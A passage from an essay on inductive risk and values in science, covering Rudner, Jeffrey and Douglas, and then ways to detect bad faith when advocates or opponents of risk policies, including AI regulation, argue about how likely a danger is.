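Rudner contrasted a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Suppose throwing away either batch costs $1 million, while selling the poisonous drug would do $500 million of harm and selling the defective buckles would do $2 million. An inspector should throw away the drug if the chance of poison is above 0.2%, but the buckles only if the chance of a defect is above 50%. If both chances are 2%, she should reject the drug and pass the buckles. These thresholds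 are break-even probabilities. The argument relies on one error being more harmful than the other, as does Price's case for taking unlikely disasters seriously.

Rudner's argument is a problem for anyone who wants scientists to settle the risk before politicians discuss the policy. If scientists must call a chemical simply "safe" or "dangerous", they need some idea of how people will respond and how bad a mistake would be.

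Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. A batch of polio vaccine may be clean enough for animals but not for children, so it makes no sense to accept once and for all that it is clean. He argued that scientists should instead report the probability that it is contaminated and let each user decide whether that is low enough. The minister and the astronomer use a break-even probability in this way. If Jeffrey is right, scientists can leave it to the people choosing a policy to weigh its costs.

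Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. His argument isn't very convincing, because a person can be 2% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists have to make many smaller decisions before they can calculate a probability. She gives the example of a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy may leave people exposed to a poison. The pathologists have to decide how sure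 they should be about each slide before anyone reports a probability to the regulator.

A defender of Jeffrey can say that the pathologists should report their doubts about the slides too. Assessors could do the same with their assumptions about dose. If they think it equally likely that the chemical has a safe threshold and that the risk is proportional to the dose, they can report an average risk of 1 in 20,000. Good assessors do something like this, and their values then have much less influence on the result. But they still have to decide how much weight to give each possibility and which ones to leave out. If they include every doubt, they may end up with a range too wide for anyone to use.

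How much opinions about the remedy can affect an estimate depends on the risk. Three centres calculated the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 separately, so nobody's opinion of space missions could have moved the result far without the others noticing. In the case of the rats, a single assumption determines whether the estimate is 1 in 10,000 or zero. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have even more freedom because they have no agreed model, so their opinions about regulation could influence their estimates at almost any step.

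Douglas says values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but must never take the place of evidence. Someone who thinks a carbon tax would be ruinous may therefore demand strong evidence of warming before supporting one, but the tax's expense is no reason to expect less warming. Similarly, a patient can reasonably want a second opinion before an unpleasant treatment, but shouldn't feel healthier because the treatment is unpleasant.

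### Suspicions of bad faith

Some people know that the two questions are separate and mix them up on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, writes that American cigarette executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953, worried that the government might act on research into smoking. They chose to call for further studies rather than dispute the results outright.

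Asking for more evidence is often reasonable, as the patient's case shows, but it becomes bad faith when no evidence would ever be enough. It is therefore worth asking people who call for more research which results would satisfy them. Dean Ball answered that question about AI in advance by saying publicly that better reasoning by the models would change his mind.

Kayser-Bril accuses AI companies of the opposite tactic, talking constantly about future risks when they face regulation. If they hope to make the public forget the harm AI does now, the tactic doesn't seem to work. SciTechDaily describes research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people stayed aware of AI's present dangers even after reading apocalyptic warnings. Busy legislators may be easier to distract than survey participants, though. In any case, a company can have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger. Its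 motives matter most when outsiders have to take its word, for example about tests that only its own staff have seen.

Advocates can also conceal their real reason for a policy by citing only its side benefits. Suppose the astronomer wants three months of stored food because she fears an impact, but speaks to the minister only about bad harvests. If the ordinary benefits are as large as she says, her motive is no reason to refuse the reserve. But she has an incentive to exaggerate them, and she may prefer deep bunkers that would survive an impact to warehouses that are easy to open in a bad year. If the policy restricts people, hiding the real reason also denies them a chance to contest that reason.

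One way to help expose this is to ask whether the advocate would still support the policy, *at the same scale*, if somebody proved that the risk was zero. On the earlier figures, the astronomer should still want the first month of food, which gains $2 billion in ordinary years, but she should drop the second and third, which would lose $1 billion and $7 billion. Bad harvests therefore justify only one of the three months she is asking for. The question has to specify the scale because otherwise she could truthfully say that she would support a food reserve anyway.

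Someone can support a policy only because they believe the risk is real without acting in bad faith. The astronomer would admit that a deflection system is pointless if no asteroid is coming, and Winter and Bullock say openly that most of their AI measures would be redundant if progress levelled off. They do have to defend their view of the risk. A policy isn't necessarily good because someone would support it even if the risk weren't real. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale and wants AI companies to change anyway, but he could still be wrong about what the changes would achieve.

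Opponents of a policy can check themselves by asking whether they would doubt the risk as much if the remedy were free, or were something they had always wanted. This is roughly Campbell and Kay's experiment, run on oneself. The minister could imagine that another country had offered to pay for the deflection system. If 1 in 10,000 then seems too low to him, the cost has been affecting his estimate.

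People may answer such questions wrongly, and an advocate who wants to seem disinterested has a reason to say yes. An advocate's past positions are better evidence. Somebody who campaigned for food reserves before hearing of the asteroid probably does care about harvests. Somebody who wanted the same budget for finding large asteroids when the risk was 1 in 5,000 and when it was 1 in 120,000 either has another reason for wanting the telescopes or isn't paying attention to the risk. It can also help to replace "nil" with a series of probabilities, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and ask at which one the advocate would give up the policy. An advocate who says the policy is only about the risk but can't name such a probability hasn't yet compared the policy's benefits with its cost.
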